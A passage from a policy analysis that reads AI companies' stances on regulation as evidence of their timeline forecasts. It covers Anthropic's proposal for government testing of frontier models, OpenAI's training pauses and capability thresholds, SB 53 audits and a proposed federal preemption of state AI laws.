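Support for expensive duties is more informative, particularly when the company would bear them itself. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model above a computing threshold for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A blocked release could cost Anthropic far more than any fine under SB 53, so the proposal is better evidence that the company thinks serious danger is close than its 2025 endorsement was. The proposal isn't conclusive evidence, because the rule would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, and a company that expected to pass the tests more easily than its rivals might profit from it.

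Limits that a company places on itself avoid the problem of rivals, but it is easy to exaggerate how much the company gives up. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one kind of training, on its latest models intended for release. When it restricted Astra further in August, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by another 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI itself noted that researchers find other uses for computing power freed by a new control. The pause also mainly shows what OpenAI thought of the models it already had, and only indirectly what it expected for 2028.

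A company's response to rules triggered by capabilities could reveal its forecast more directly. If a law imposed strict duties once a model could do the work of a senior AI researcher, a developer that thinks this is twenty years away would lose little by agreeing, whereas one that expects it next year would soon face those duties. If a company that plays down fast progress fights such a rule hard, it may expect to reach the threshold sooner than it admits. Lehane asked in September 2026 for national rules based on capabilities and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He didn't say which capabilities should trigger them, so OpenAI has not yet accepted a threshold that it would cross by meeting its own goal for 2028.

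The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, the last year in which Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" was likely to arrive. On his forecast, the audits would have started too late to be much use, which might be why Anthropic didn't object publicly when the legislature dropped the requirement. But the same forecast was also a reason to ask for earlier audits, which Anthropic didn't do.

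How companies respond to the length of any federal override may be the most useful test of whether expected timelines explain their positions. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have suspended state laws for three years. Those years could cover the whole period that matters to a company that expects transformative AI by 2028, so it should care intensely about what federal rules apply during that time. A company that expects transformative AI in 2040 could treat the suspension as a brief interruption.
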